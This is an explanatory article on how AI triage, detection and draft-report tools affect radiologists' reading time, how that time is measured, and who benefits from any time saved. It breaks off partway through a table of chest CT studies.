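# Reading time and productivity pressure when radiologists use AI

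## How a scan is read and signed, and how the time is measured

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A radiologist is a physician who interprets the images and writes a report for the doctor who ordered them. A study is one examination of one patient, read and reported as a unit.

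Some artificial intelligence (AI) programs now mark suspicious spots on the images, others reorder the waiting studies, and the newest write a first draft of the report. Hospitals want these programs partly because radiologists are in short supply. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) point to growing demand for imaging and too few radiologists worldwide. AI might let each radiologist read faster, but it might also give them one more thing to check or make it easier to sign without checking. Telling these effects apart requires care with the term "reading time", because researchers have used it for anything from fifteen seconds to several hours.

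### From the order to the signature

Each imaging study starts with an order from the treating doctor. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, states that the order should include the relevant signs and symptoms, and that a specific question also helps. A technologist then takes the images, one or two for a chest X-ray or several hundred thin cross-sections for a CT of the abdomen. The images go to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and displays them, and the study joins the worklist, the queue from which radiologists pick their next case. It may wait there for minutes or days.

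The radiologist opens the chest X-ray, glances at the reason for the order, checks the heart, lungs, bones and any tubes, and puts the previous X-ray alongside if there is one. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea took an average of about 15 seconds to read a chest X-ray without AI.

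To read an abdominal CT, the radiologist scrolls up and down through the liver, pancreas, kidneys, bowel and blood vessels, often in more than one plane. If there is an older CT, the radiologist must find the same spot on it to tell whether a lesion has grown. Two radiologists at University Hospital Basel timed themselves on 57 abdominal CTs and averaged just under 16 minutes per scan (Sexauer and Bestler, 2022, *Time Is Money*).

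Most radiologists dictate the report into speech-recognition software, often starting from a template. The American College of Radiology suggests including the clinical background, the findings, any limitations of the study, a comparison with earlier studies, and an "impression", or conclusion, with a specific diagnosis where possible. The report can be two lines long for a normal chest X-ray, but for the CT it is closer to a paragraph per organ. The radiologist then corrects transcription errors, checks that the impression agrees with the findings, and signs. In a teaching hospital a resident (a physician in training) may have written the first version, and an emergency doctor may already have acted on a preliminary report.

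Signing makes the report final. The American College of Radiology wants radiologists to proofread it first, and accepts electronic signatures if access to the device is secure. The Canadian Association of Radiologists also asks for proofreading in its *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025), and wants the report to show clearly when someone other than the person who dictated it has signed it. These are professional norms, and the American College describes its parameters as educational tools, not a legal standard of care.

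Payment rules are stricter. Under *Teaching Physician Services* (2011), a manual text from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, a teaching physician's signature alone on a report means Medicare assumes that physician personally performed the interpretation. If a resident prepared and signed the report, the teaching physician must state that they personally reviewed both the image and the resident's interpretation. Medicare does not pay if the teaching physician only countersigns. CMS's later *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2024) keep the core requirement that a physician other than a resident must generally perform the interpretation.

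CMS wrote these rules about residents, not software. An AI draft carries no signature, so the sole-signature rule seems to apply when a radiologist alone signs one. The radiologist would then be vouching for having interpreted the images in person. The 2011 text contains no rule on how long the interpretation must take or whether the radiologist must look at the images before reading a draft.

### Where AI enters

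A triage tool analyzes the images soon after the scan ends and, if it finds possible signs of something urgent, such as bleeding in the brain, moves the study up the worklist or sends an alert. Some triage tools are instead used to determine who reads a study, or whether one or two radiologists read it.

A detection aid marks suspected lesions on the images. In the hospital that Shin and colleagues studied, the AI's result is a second image behind the original X-ray. The radiologist scrolls down to it and sees an outline around each suspected lesion, an abbreviation for its type, and a score from 0 to 100%. Lesions scoring below 15% get no outline. Radiologists can skip the result or view it before studying the original X-ray. The same product also puts each study's highest score in a column of the worklist, where radiologists can sort by it, so it does both detection and triage.

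Radiologists use the AI's draft report at the writing stage, though the software may have produced it long before. In the 12-hospital system where Huang and colleagues worked, a server received each X-ray as the technologist finished, along with the reason for the order and one earlier study, and produced a report in a median of three seconds. The radiologist could then open a template already filled with the AI's text and edit it, much as a senior physician edits a resident's report. The radiologist can therefore see the AI's conclusion before forming their own.

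Much of the evidence concerns the older tools. In *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024) found 48 papers on AI in real clinical imaging of all kinds, including colonoscopy. They classed 25 as detection, 18 as prioritization, 5 as outlining organs or lesions, and none as report writing.

The American College of Radiology (2026) announced that its Council had approved a first practice parameter for imaging AI. The preview text of the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* states that practices and their physicians are responsible and liable for the care they give with AI. It also warns against using triage software for diagnosis when its maker did not intend that use, unless the practice has made an informed decision to do so.

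### What each clock measures

Reading time is the time a radiologist spends actively working between opening the images and finishing the report. It includes viewing time, spent looking at the images, and documentation time, spent on the report from the first dictated word or opened template to the last correction. In practice the two overlap, since radiologists dictate while they scroll, and ordinary hospital logs do not record where they are looking. Turnaround time runs from either the order or the end of the scan to the signature, so it includes all the waiting. Throughput is the number of studies a radiologist or a department reports in a shift or a month.

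Suppose the abdominal CT leaves the scanner at 10:00. The timings here are invented, and they pretend that viewing and documentation do not overlap.

| | No AI | Triage | Draft report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan complete | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Images opened | 10:44 | 10:32 | 10:44 |
| Report signed | 11:00 | 10:48 | 10:57 |
| Turnaround time (from scan) | 60 min | 48 min | 57 min |
| Reading time | 16 min | 16 min | 13 min |
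| Viewing time | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Documentation time | 6 min | 6 min | 3 min |

Triage shortens the turnaround time by 12 minutes but leaves the reading time at 16 minutes. The radiologist reads this study earlier, so with the same staff, another patient's study waits longer. The draft report shortens the reading time to 13 minutes. All 3 minutes saved come from documentation, and the radiologist still views the images for 10 minutes. But a log that records only the opening and the signature would also show 13 minutes if the radiologist had cut viewing from 10 minutes to 7 and dictated for as long as before. With less viewing time, the radiologist could miss a small tumor in the pancreas.

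The triage column resembles a real case. Wenderott and colleagues list a US hospital where average turnaround time fell from 59 minutes 54 seconds to 47 minutes 36 seconds with a triage tool for chest CT. Average reading time barely changed, from 26 minutes 30 seconds to 26 minutes 18 seconds.

The name a paper gives a time measure may not make clear which interval it covers, so the definition is worth checking. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) use "reading time" for the interval from the order to the diagnosis, which averages 3.6 hours.

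Two other quantities put pressure on reading times. The work relative value unit (work RVU) is the US measure of how much physician work a service involves, and many employers use it to set productivity targets. A given type of CT earns the same number of work RVUs whether it takes eight minutes or thirty. The time budget is the average number of minutes available per study, given staffing, volume and targets. A radiologist with 240 minutes to report 20 abdominal CTs has a budget of 12 minutes per scan, regardless of how much time the scans require.

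### Why timestamps mislead

An easy way to measure reading time is to use the timestamps that hospital software already records. Sexauer and Bestler did this for 108,310 CTs from 2010 to 2021. They measured the time from when the radiologist began dictating to when the radiologist first saved the report. This interval excludes any time spent looking at the scan before dictating and any editing after the first save.

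Interruptions can make the logged time too short or too long. A radiologist who takes an urgent call may save the report at once, and the log shows two minutes for a CT that took fifteen. Another leaves the report open overnight, and the log shows hours. Neither case is unusual. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* cites workflow analyses in which someone interrupted the radiologist every 4 to 12 minutes, and an average of 72 phone calls in a 12-hour night shift. At that rate, a radiologist who takes 16 minutes to read an abdominal CT can expect at least one interruption. Stopping the clock during the call would not fully correct the logged time. In the experiment behind *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, interrupted readers took longer over the task because they remembered less well which parts of the image they had already searched.

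Radiologists also keep several studies open at once. For example, a long CT may stay open in the background while they read a few quick X-rays, so the same minutes are counted toward more than one study. A finished report can sit unsigned while the radiologist waits for a colleague's opinion or saves up a batch to sign before lunch. If reading time is measured up to the signature, it includes that delay.

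A few such cases are enough to distort an average. Suppose five CTs took 14, 15, 16, 17 and 140 minutes, the last because it included a long lunch break. The median, or middle value, is 16 minutes, but the mean is just over 40. The raw Basel data for abdominal CT are very similar, with a median of 16.0 minutes and a mean of 40.7.

Sexauer and Bestler tried to remove the outliers by assuming that true reading times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). This lowered the abdominal mean to 17.9 minutes, close to the 15.8 minutes that the two radiologists had timed directly. Over all body regions, the method gave 16.6 minutes, compared with 16.0 in 329 timed reports. The method is less reliable than this agreement suggests, because the cleaned abdominal data still have a standard deviation of 32 minutes. A normal distribution that wide, with a mean of about 18 minutes, would give more than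 a quarter of the CTs a reading time below zero.

Shin and colleagues instead excluded every chest X-ray that took longer than 51 seconds to read (2,472 out of 21,152), reasoning that something else had probably interrupted the reading. Some of those readings surely were interrupted, but a difficult X-ray can also take a minute. If AI makes difficult cases slower to read, the cutoff excludes part of that slowdown.

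Reporting the median avoids the cutoff, but multiplying it by the number of studies doesn't give the total hours of work. If AI saves half a minute on nine studies out of ten and adds ten minutes to the tenth, the median falls but total reading time rises.

Reading times are even harder to compare between hospitals. Without AI, the radiologists in Huang and colleagues' data averaged 189 seconds of documentation time per X-ray, and most of those were chest X-rays. In Yongin, opening, looking and transcribing together averaged 15 seconds. The Americans are unlikely to have worked more than twelve times slower. Longer reports, different start and stop events, and different handling of long intervals are likelier explanations, but readers often can't check. Of the 33 papers in Wenderott and colleagues' review that measured time, 17 do not report how they obtained it.

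### Timed experiments and clinical work

The alternative is a reader experiment, in which researchers choose a set of past studies and time radiologists reading them with and without AI. When the same radiologists read the same cases both ways, a difference in time cannot be due to one group of patients being easier. The researchers also control when timing starts and stops.

Timed reading experiments leave out the rest of a radiologist's job. Nobody phones, the answers don't affect any patient's treatment, and often there is no full report to write. The researchers may also have included far more disease than a radiologist would see on an ordinary day. *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*, a survey of radiologists' own estimates, cites a figure of up to 50% of working time for non-interpretive tasks and switching between tasks. If that is right, a real 20% saving in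 reading time could amount to as little as 10% of the working day.

In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a neuroradiologist with 25 years of experience completed 30 cases in 43 minutes without AI and in 28 minutes with it. Without AI, that is under a minute and a half per brain tumor MRI, which suggests a much narrower task than reading and reporting such a scan from scratch. The 35% saving may be real for that task and still be a poor guide to how much time a hospital would save.

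AI's measured effect on chest X-ray reading time can differ widely between experiments and everyday practice. Shin and colleagues describe a reader experiment by Sung and colleagues in which six radiologists read 228 X-rays, and AI halved the mean time from 24 seconds to 12. They also describe a study of everyday health screening by Kim and colleagues, in which the median time rose with AI from 14 seconds to 19. The difference can't be attributed to the setting alone, because one figure is a mean and the other a median, and people who come for screening are mostly healthy. It is still a good reason not to assume that time saved in an experiment will also be saved in the clinic. Wenderott and colleagues limited their review to real clinical settings because laboratory studies lack the demands of everyday care.

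Reading times measured in clinical practice are hard to compare because the cases are not held constant. Shin and colleagues switched the AI display on and off by month. Of the X-rays that participants read, 37.4% had an abnormal AI score in the months with AI, compared with 44.5% in the months without. Radiologists could see the scores in the worklist during the AI months, and Shin and colleagues suspect that they may have picked the easy X-rays. These take less time with or without AI, so a drop in the overall average could come partly from the choice of cases. Shin and colleagues also compared reading times separately for normal and abnormal X-rays, which removes some of this distortion, but radiologists could still have picked the easier cases within each group.

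## Four views of what AI does to a radiologist's attention

Radiologists, software developers and hospital executives disagree about whether AI leaves more time to look at each scan, and about how much that time matters. Four views account for most of the disagreement. Some people hold more than one, and several have a financial interest in the answer.

### AI gives time back

After deciding what an X-ray shows, a radiologist still has to produce a report, and much of its wording is routine. If software drafts the report, the radiologist only has to correct it, and can spend the time saved looking at images or talking to the doctor who ordered them. The developers of the draft-report system at Northwestern Medicine, the hospital network where Huang and colleagues worked, make this argument most confidently.

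Hall (2025) interviewed Samir Abboud, the chief of emergency radiology, for *Can Generative AI Reinvent Radiology Reporting?* Abboud says the radiologist first reaches a conclusion about the patient, then reads the AI's draft, decides whether to agree with it and makes any corrections. His colleague Mozziyar Etemadi compares the system to an assistant. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How Northwestern Medicine spends 100 times less on AI*, he says radiology has no widely used equivalent of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants who help doctors in other specialties.

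Abboud claims in Northwestern Engineering's *New AI Transforms Radiology with Speed, Accuracy Never Seen Before* (2025) that the system doubled his and his colleagues' efficiency. They measured a much smaller average saving, 15.5% of documentation time per X-ray. Northwestern's technology has two approved patents and is in the early stages of commercialization, so its developers have a reason to prefer the larger number.

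*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Hardner, 2026) quotes Jeff Chang, a radiologist who co-founded the reporting-software company Rad AI. Chang wants radiologists to become the "doctor's doctor" again, with more time to study images and ask ordering physicians exactly what they need. He also sells the product he is describing. Rad AI says it has more than 200 customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *RSNA Ventures, on heels of launch, taps Rad AI*.

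Some of Chang's numbers look too high. He says reporting took up 75 to 80% of a radiologist's day before AI. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025) averaged two observational studies and got 67% for performing and interpreting imaging studies, even though that includes looking at the images. Chang also says his company's tool for writing impressions saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. That would let a radiologist do nine hours of work in eight, a gain of 12.5%, yet he suggests that saving an hour a day could raise productivity by 25% or more. An hour per shift would still be useful if the radiologist could spend it on the difficult scans.

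### AI adds things to check

Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, is optimistic about draft reports but less so about the older detection and triage software. He told Hardner that this software can slow radiology down, because radiologists have to follow up every detection and work out which ones are false.

Most diseases are rare enough in a day's scans that false marks can easily outnumber true ones. Suppose a detection aid analyzes 1,000 chest X-rays, and 10 of them show the disease it looks for. It catches 9 of those and wrongly marks 5% of the other 990, or about 50. At 15 seconds each, the X-rays would take 250 minutes to read without AI. If the radiologist needs an extra 30 seconds to dismiss each false mark, that adds 25 minutes, or 10%, so the AI has to save at least 25 minutes elsewhere to keep total reading time from rising.

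Some false marks are easy to dismiss, such as the surgical staples that one model labels as hemorrhage, an example in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Other false marks need a second look. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray triage in the UK's National Health Service, one radiologist felt obliged to question the software's interpretation every time, even though about 90% of what it flagged was not significant. The radiologist guessed that this might reduce the X-rays they reported each week from 1,500 to 1,400. Two other radiologists also said the software lengthened their reading times, but most participants noticed little or no effect on their workload.

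Andrew Moriarity, president of a radiology practice in Michigan and a self-described AI optimist, complains about the mental load of using AI as well as the time it takes. "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI," he told Issue Number One.

Radiologists may also have to document their disagreements with the AI. Parikh and Lexa explain in *Radiologist burnout* (2026) that some hospitals keep the AI's marks permanently in the image archive. If a radiologist dismisses a mark that turns out to be a tumor, a lawyer can find the mark later. Some radiologists therefore write in the report why they think the AI is wrong, which takes time and does little for the patient.

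The best-known estimate of the extra work comes from Kwee and Kwee (2021), two radiologists at Dutch hospitals. For *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future*, they drew a random sample of 440 imaging papers published in 2019. Each judged which results his own hospital could use, and whether those results would lengthen or shorten the time needed to acquire, process and interpret images. The radiologist at the general hospital judged 37 AI papers usable and expected 32 of them to increase the workload. The radiologist at the academic hospital judged 38 usable, and expected 33 to increase the workload and 3 to reduce it. He expected a smaller share of papers on other subjects to increase it, 105 of 248.

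These are two people's judgments, and nobody timed anything. The papers are also from 2019, before hospitals had draft-report systems like Northwestern's. Kwee and Kwee acknowledge most of this, but Parikh and Lexa later cite the estimate a little more firmly, as a finding that the AI studies increased radiologists' workload.

Surveys of people who use AI at work only partly support this view. *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology*, a survey by the European Society of Radiology, found that only a minority of users had seen the workload fall. In *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals*, 17 of 34 respondents reported no change in workload from AI and 11 reported a reduction. These results suggest that AI often fails to save work, which is a weaker claim than saying it adds work.

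Abboud is enthusiastic about draft reports but agrees that false alarms are a burden. He told Hall that he used to get 30 or 40 flags a day for collapsed lungs, and that Northwestern's system cut this to one or two a week by checking whether the finding was already known. He remembers those flags as reliable, though 22 of the 78 in the published trial were not collapsed lungs. If other tools can reduce their false alarms this much, the second view will be much weaker.

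### Employers and rising volume take the saved time

Ruthven and Agten (2025), in *AI productivity will not benefit employed radiologists*, accept that AI will make radiologists more productive, and ask who profits. Their answer is employers, AI vendors and private-equity firms. Christoph Agten is a musculoskeletal radiologist, and Heathcote Ruthven is a content and sales strategist at Agten Radiology, according to Ward, in *Who will get rich out of radiology AI?*

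Ruthven and Agten think the shortage of radiologists makes their jobs less secure, because scarce and expensive labor is the most profitable kind to automate. Many radiologists expect the shortage to protect them. Ruthven and Agten also point out that radiologists make fewer of the staffing decisions than they used to. Between 2012 and 2024, the share of US practices owned by radiologists fell from 63% to 46%, and private equity's share rose from 1% to 13%.

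Their historical model comes from the economist James Bessen. An American weaver in 1900 could produce 50 times as much cloth as one in 1800, but cheap cloth raised demand so much that the number of weaving jobs quadrupled. After 1920, output per weaver kept growing by about 3% a year while demand stagnated, and employers cut jobs. Ruthven and Agten think radiology may follow the same pattern. So far, demand for scans has grown faster than productivity, but they doubt that it always will.

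Swedish breast screening, where AI cut the reading workload by 44%, is weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that one radiologist with AI can now do the job of two. Swedish screening normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI stood in for one of them, but a hospital that uses only one reader has no second reader to replace.

Ruthven and Agten write about pay and jobs. Their subject is connected to the attention each scan receives because whoever sets the schedule decides what happens to a saved minute. Suppose the radiologist with 240 minutes for 20 abdominal CTs, or 12 minutes per scan, spends 6 of those minutes on viewing and 6 on documentation. AI then cuts documentation to 3 minutes.

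| CTs in 240 minutes | Minutes per CT | Documentation | Left for viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, without AI | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 20, with AI | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 24, with AI | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 30, with AI | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Viewing time rises by half if the employer leaves the list at 20 scans, but if the employer raises it to 30, each scan gets a minute less than it did before the AI, even though the AI worked as promised.

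Huang and colleagues, who developed the Northwestern system, measure the time it saves in staffing. They calculate that draft reports reduced the number of shifts needed to cover the X-rays from roughly 79 to 67. A department that schedules only 67 shifts gives its radiologists no extra time to look at each image. Northwestern Engineering also presents the system as an answer to imaging volumes that grow by up to 5% a year while training positions grow by 2%. That is a good reason to want faster reporting, but it depends on radiologists using the saved time to read more scans.

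In many US practices pay depends on work RVUs, so a radiologist who finishes early can earn more by opening another study, even without pressure from an employer. Parikh and Lexa compare the pursuit of efficiency to a treadmill on which radiologists run faster and faster until they collapse, and they argue for leaving some slack in the day.

### Quick review can be good review

Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin, two American radiologists, argue that a radiologist can read quickly without being careless. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, their case is that radiologists tend to be faster and more accurate with the kinds of studies they trained for, because they are familiar with them and confident about them. Slow readers often say they are being careful, but a radiologist can also be slow because the images are unfamiliar.

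Muroff and Berlin conclude that speed isn't one of the factors that influence accuracy. This goes further than their evidence. Their main complaint is that the existing studies are too small and anecdotal to establish anything, so speed could still do harm. Some radiologists may be naturally fast and very good, but that doesn't tell us what happens when a radiologist who is comfortable at 16 minutes per CT has to read one in 10.

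Stephen Waite and colleagues defend fast reading with arithmetic that Morton sets out in *Is it medical negligence to interpret an image quickly?* A private-practice radiologist who generates 14,000 relative value units a year needs about 63 per working day, or roughly 34 CTs of the abdomen and pelvis. At 679 images per CT, a radiologist who reads for seven hours has 1.1 seconds per image, and less than one second after phone calls and breaks. Waite and colleagues conclude that reading an image in under a second is the current standard of care, so a court shouldn't treat it as negligence.

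The same figures work out to about 12 minutes per scan, compared with the 16 that the two Basel radiologists needed for an abdominal CT. The calculation is a reasonable defense for an individual radiologist in court because it shows that such speeds are normal, but it doesn't measure how many tumors radiologists miss when they read that fast.

Others think some studies don't need a radiologist. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol propose dividing the work between humans and AI. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Rajpurkar argues that radiologists who work alongside AI don't know when to trust it and when to trust themselves. In one version of the proposal, AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the rest get both. For example,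 an AI might clear normal screening studies and send abnormal ones to a radiologist. This would avoid half-hearted checks, because each study would get either a radiologist's real attention or none. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programs in clinics first.

Some hospital executives want to move faster. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system* covers a March 2026 panel where Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it. AI would read screening mammograms first, and radiologists would double-check the abnormal ones. Katz expects major savings, which his hospitals would keep.

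David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, told the panel that a negative result from its AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000 for women not at high risk. Most screened women don't have cancer, so if 50 in 10,000 do, even a program that called every mammogram normal would be wrong only 50 times in 10,000. The AI's rate is much better than that, but checking Lubarsky's claim that it beats humans requires the radiologists' rate for the same women.

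Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately harm and kill patients. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* also rejects Katz's proposal, arguing that AI isn't ready to replace radiologists in any meaningful or scalable way. Neither side is neutral, because radiologists have jobs to protect and Katz has costs to cut.

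### Which views can be true together

The first two views are mostly about different software, and Langlotz holds both. In his 2025 paper, he assumes that draft reports will cut interpretation time by 20%, that triage software will cut it by 1%, and that detection aids will cut it by 5% for X-rays and not at all for other studies. He also assumes that AI working alone could remove 40% of the time radiologists spend on X-rays and 50% of the time they spend on mammograms, which is part of the fourth view.

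Langlotz then multiplies these effects. Out of 100 hours of X-ray reading, delegation to AI leaves 60, draft reports reduce that to 48, and detection aids to just under 46. Over all of a radiologist's tasks, his model gives a 33% reduction in hours within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. He expects growing scan volumes to more than use up the saved time. He therefore agrees with the third view about where the time goes, but he sees it as good news because radiologists' workload would grow more slowly than without AI.

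Many of the inputs are Langlotz's guesses, and his estimate of the saving from delegation is probably too high. It is based on research in which AI could clear up to 40% of outpatient X-rays as almost certainly normal. Normal X-rays are quicker to read, so removing 40% of X-rays reduces the work by less than 40%.

The radiologist would also have a harder list. Parikh and Lexa worry about the stress of reading only complex cases all day. A time budget based on the old mix of easy and hard studies would then allow too little time.

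The first and third views agree that AI can save minutes but disagree about whether radiologists get to spend them on the scans they already have. The fourth view affects how much this matters. If faster reading is harmless, a radiologist whose saved minutes are filled with more scans may be tired and underpaid, but patients are no worse off. If faster reading causes misses, the longer worklist harms patients as well.

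Five factual questions divide the views:

1. **Does AI change reading time?** The first view needs a saving and the second predicts a loss. Both could be right about different tools.
2. **Who gets the saved minutes?** They could go to a longer look at the same scan, a conversation with the ordering doctor, more scans, or fewer paid shifts.
3. **Does speed cause misses?** The useful comparison is between the same radiologist reading at a comfortable pace and under pressure.
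4. **Do hurried readers still check the AI?** Abboud's way of working depends on the radiologist forming an opinion before reading the draft, but a radiologist who is behind schedule can open the draft first.
5. **Does answerability protect the check?** Parikh and Lexa cite evidence that radiologists look more culpable when they miss something the AI had marked. That is a strong reason to examine the marks, but a weaker one to search the rest of the image.

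## When AI marks findings or sorts studies: is reading faster or slower?

Two teams pooled the research on AI and reading time and reached different answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of human and artificial intelligence collaboration on workload reduction*, reviewed 36 papers and estimated that AI cuts reading time by 27% when clinicians can see its output while they read. Wenderott and colleagues (2024) ran three meta-analyses, each combining the results of several papers, and found no significant change in any. The teams accepted different kinds of evidence, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

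### Why the pooled results differ

Wenderott and colleagues accepted only papers from real clinical care, and just 12 of these went into their meta-analyses. Chen and colleagues looked for any comparison of reading time, or of the number of readings, in tasks where clinicians search images for disease, so their average could include timed experiments. Their 95% confidence interval of 18% to 36% describes the uncertainty in that average, and one hospital's result could easily fall outside it. Chen and colleagues urge caution because the papers they included vary so much in results and quality.

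Wenderott and colleagues also found that 22 of the 33 papers that measured time (67%) reported a reduction, which was statistically significant in 13. But the papers timed different things. Three timed cancer specialists outlining organs on CTs to plan radiotherapy. This takes 25 to 40 minutes by hand, and AI that drew a first version shortened it by 30 to 51%. Other papers timed how long scans waited in the queue, or how long a doctor took to withdraw the scope during a colonoscopy.

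Only 11 of the papers measured how long it took to read a scan. Seven found faster reading with AI, four of them significantly. The other four found slower reading, two of them significantly. The results range from 53% faster to 29% slower. By the usual statistic, 96% of the variation between papers in the meta-analysis of CT reading times comes from real differences rather than chance. A hospital can't learn much about its own tool from an average of such different results, and the average doesn't show that AI has no effect.

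The underlying research is weak too. Wenderott and colleagues rated 40 of the 45 non-randomized papers at serious or critical risk of bias, and all three randomized trials at high risk.

In three papers in the review, radiologists finished reading as usual and only then looked at the AI's marks. The AI therefore had no chance to save them time, and the extra time is just the time they spent checking the marks. Checking added 23 seconds to mammograms that took 118 seconds to read. For chest CTs, it added 22 seconds to a 75-second reading in one paper and 33 seconds to a reading of nearly 5 minutes in another. A radiologist who sees the marks from the start may spend less time checking them, but reading gets faster only if the marks save more time than checking them takes.

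Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues published a newer review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, in November 2026. They found 21 papers, 18 of them retrospective, and judged them too different to combine, but noticed that the efficiency gains came mostly from normal studies.

### How often the AI flags something

Chest X-ray reading times that Shin and colleagues measured at Yongin Severance Hospital suggest why normal studies matter so much. Radiologists averaged 13.3 seconds per X-ray with the AI display on and 14.8 seconds with it off. Nearly all of the saving came from X-rays on which the AI found nothing, which took 10.8 seconds with AI and 13.1 without. When the AI flagged something, reading took 18.6 seconds with AI and 18.4 without, which is not a significant difference.

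Shin and colleagues suggest that a clean result gives radiologists the confidence to finish a normal X-ray sooner. A flagged lesion gives them something to evaluate and describe, whether or not the AI is right. The time a tool saves therefore depends on how often it flags something. If *p* is the flagged share and *c* is the number of extra seconds each flag costs, the average saving per X-ray in Yongin is:

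2.2 × (1 − *p*) − *c* × *p*

The 2.2 is the number of seconds saved on a clean X-ray, and *c* was only about 0.2. The table also shows what would happen if each flag added 5 seconds, an invented figure.

| Share of X-rays flagged | Average saving if a flag costs 0.2 s | Average saving if a flag costs 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 s | 1.5 s |
| 20% | 1.7 s | 0.8 s |
| 31% | 1.5 s | 0 s |
| 41% | 1.2 s | −0.8 s |
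| 60% | 0.8 s | −2.1 s |

At 5 seconds per flag, the saving vanishes when the AI flags about 31% of X-rays. The AI in Yongin actually flagged 41% over the whole period, so a flag could have cost at most 3.2 extra seconds before the tool began to slow radiologists down. (Working backward from the published averages gives a flagged share of about 32%, probably because those averages are model estimates rather than simple means.)

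At the true share of 41%, the formula gives a saving of 1.2 seconds per X-ray, compared with 1.5 in the headline result. The difference may come from the easier mix of X-rays that radiologists read in the months with AI. Even a saving of 1.5 seconds would add up to only two and a half minutes a day for a radiologist who reads 100 chest X-rays.

The results for different groups of patients fit this explanation. With AI, radiologists saved 2.4 seconds on X-rays from outpatient clinics and 0.9 seconds on those from general wards. They saved 0.6 seconds in the emergency room and took 1.0 second longer in intensive care, where few X-rays are normal, but both of these differences could be due to chance.

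Radiologists also spent more time on X-rays with higher abnormality scores, and the display strengthened this effect. A nodule score 50 points higher was associated with about 5 extra seconds of reading when the display was off and about 8 when it was on. Seeing a high score seems to make radiologists look longer at the X-rays that most need it, which may be a good use of the time.

The 2.2 seconds saved on clean X-rays are harder to interpret. A radiologist might have skipped an unnecessary second look, or one that would have found something the AI missed, and reading times alone can't show which.

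Mammogram readers in Singapore also saved more time when there was no cancer, though AI made malignant cases faster to read too. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* reports average savings of 18 seconds on non-malignant cases and 11 seconds on malignant ones.

### When checking the AI takes an extra step

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, found the opposite pattern at three Korean health screening centers that used an earlier version of the Yongin software. The median reading time rose from 14 seconds in November 2019, before the centers had AI, to 19 seconds in August 2020. With AI, normal X-rays took longer to read and abnormal ones took less time.

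The regression coefficients in Kim and colleagues' study make sense on a logarithmic scale, where they mean that with AI, normal X-rays took about 22% longer to read and abnormal ones about 15% less time. The paper describes both changes as 0.2 seconds, but this is almost certainly a misreading of the coefficients. If they were in seconds, one of the radiologists would have needed only 2.3 seconds to read a normal X-ray without AI.

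How the software displayed its results may explain the slowdown. Radiologists at the screening centers looked at the original X-ray and then checked the AI's result on a separate image, even if the X-ray was plainly normal. In Yongin, the AI's score also appeared in the worklist, so radiologists could see when the AI had found nothing without having to open another image. An extra step on every X-ray slows health screening in particular, because most people screened are healthy.

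The radiologists also had many flags to dismiss. The AI flagged the X-rays of 621 of the 3,113 people screened, and the radiologists reported 343 of those 621 as normal.

The comparison is limited because it involves only three radiologists, one per center, and one of them took about three times as long as another. The people screened also differed somewhat between the two months, and the share of abnormal reports rose from 8.7% to 11%. The slowdown remained after Kim and colleagues adjusted for the radiologist and the type of finding.

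AI speeds up some radiologists but not others, even when they read the same X-rays with the same software. At the Technical University of Munich, Lemke and colleagues had five radiologists read X-rays from 1,200 patients five times each, once without AI and once with each of four commercial tools. The sessions were at least two weeks apart. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, three of the five radiologists became significantly faster, saving a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case.

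None of the four tools consistently improved accuracy. For fluid around the lungs and for nodules, some radiologists became less accurate with certain tools because of extra false positives. Four of the five radiologists nevertheless felt more confident with AI. All five had six years of experience or less, so the results may not apply to more experienced radiologists.

### Chest CT: large savings and a randomized trial without one

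Chest CTs take minutes to read, so AI has more time to save. Five comparisons give quite different answers.

| Comparison | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, three radiologists, 2021 | 7 min 1 s | 5 min 28 s | −22% |
| Rotterdam, one year before and after | 21.3 min | 18.2 min | −15% |
| Reader experiment on lung cancer | 133 s | 116 s | −13% |
| Pilot of a nodule tool, 90 days | 13.0 min | 12.2 min | −6% |
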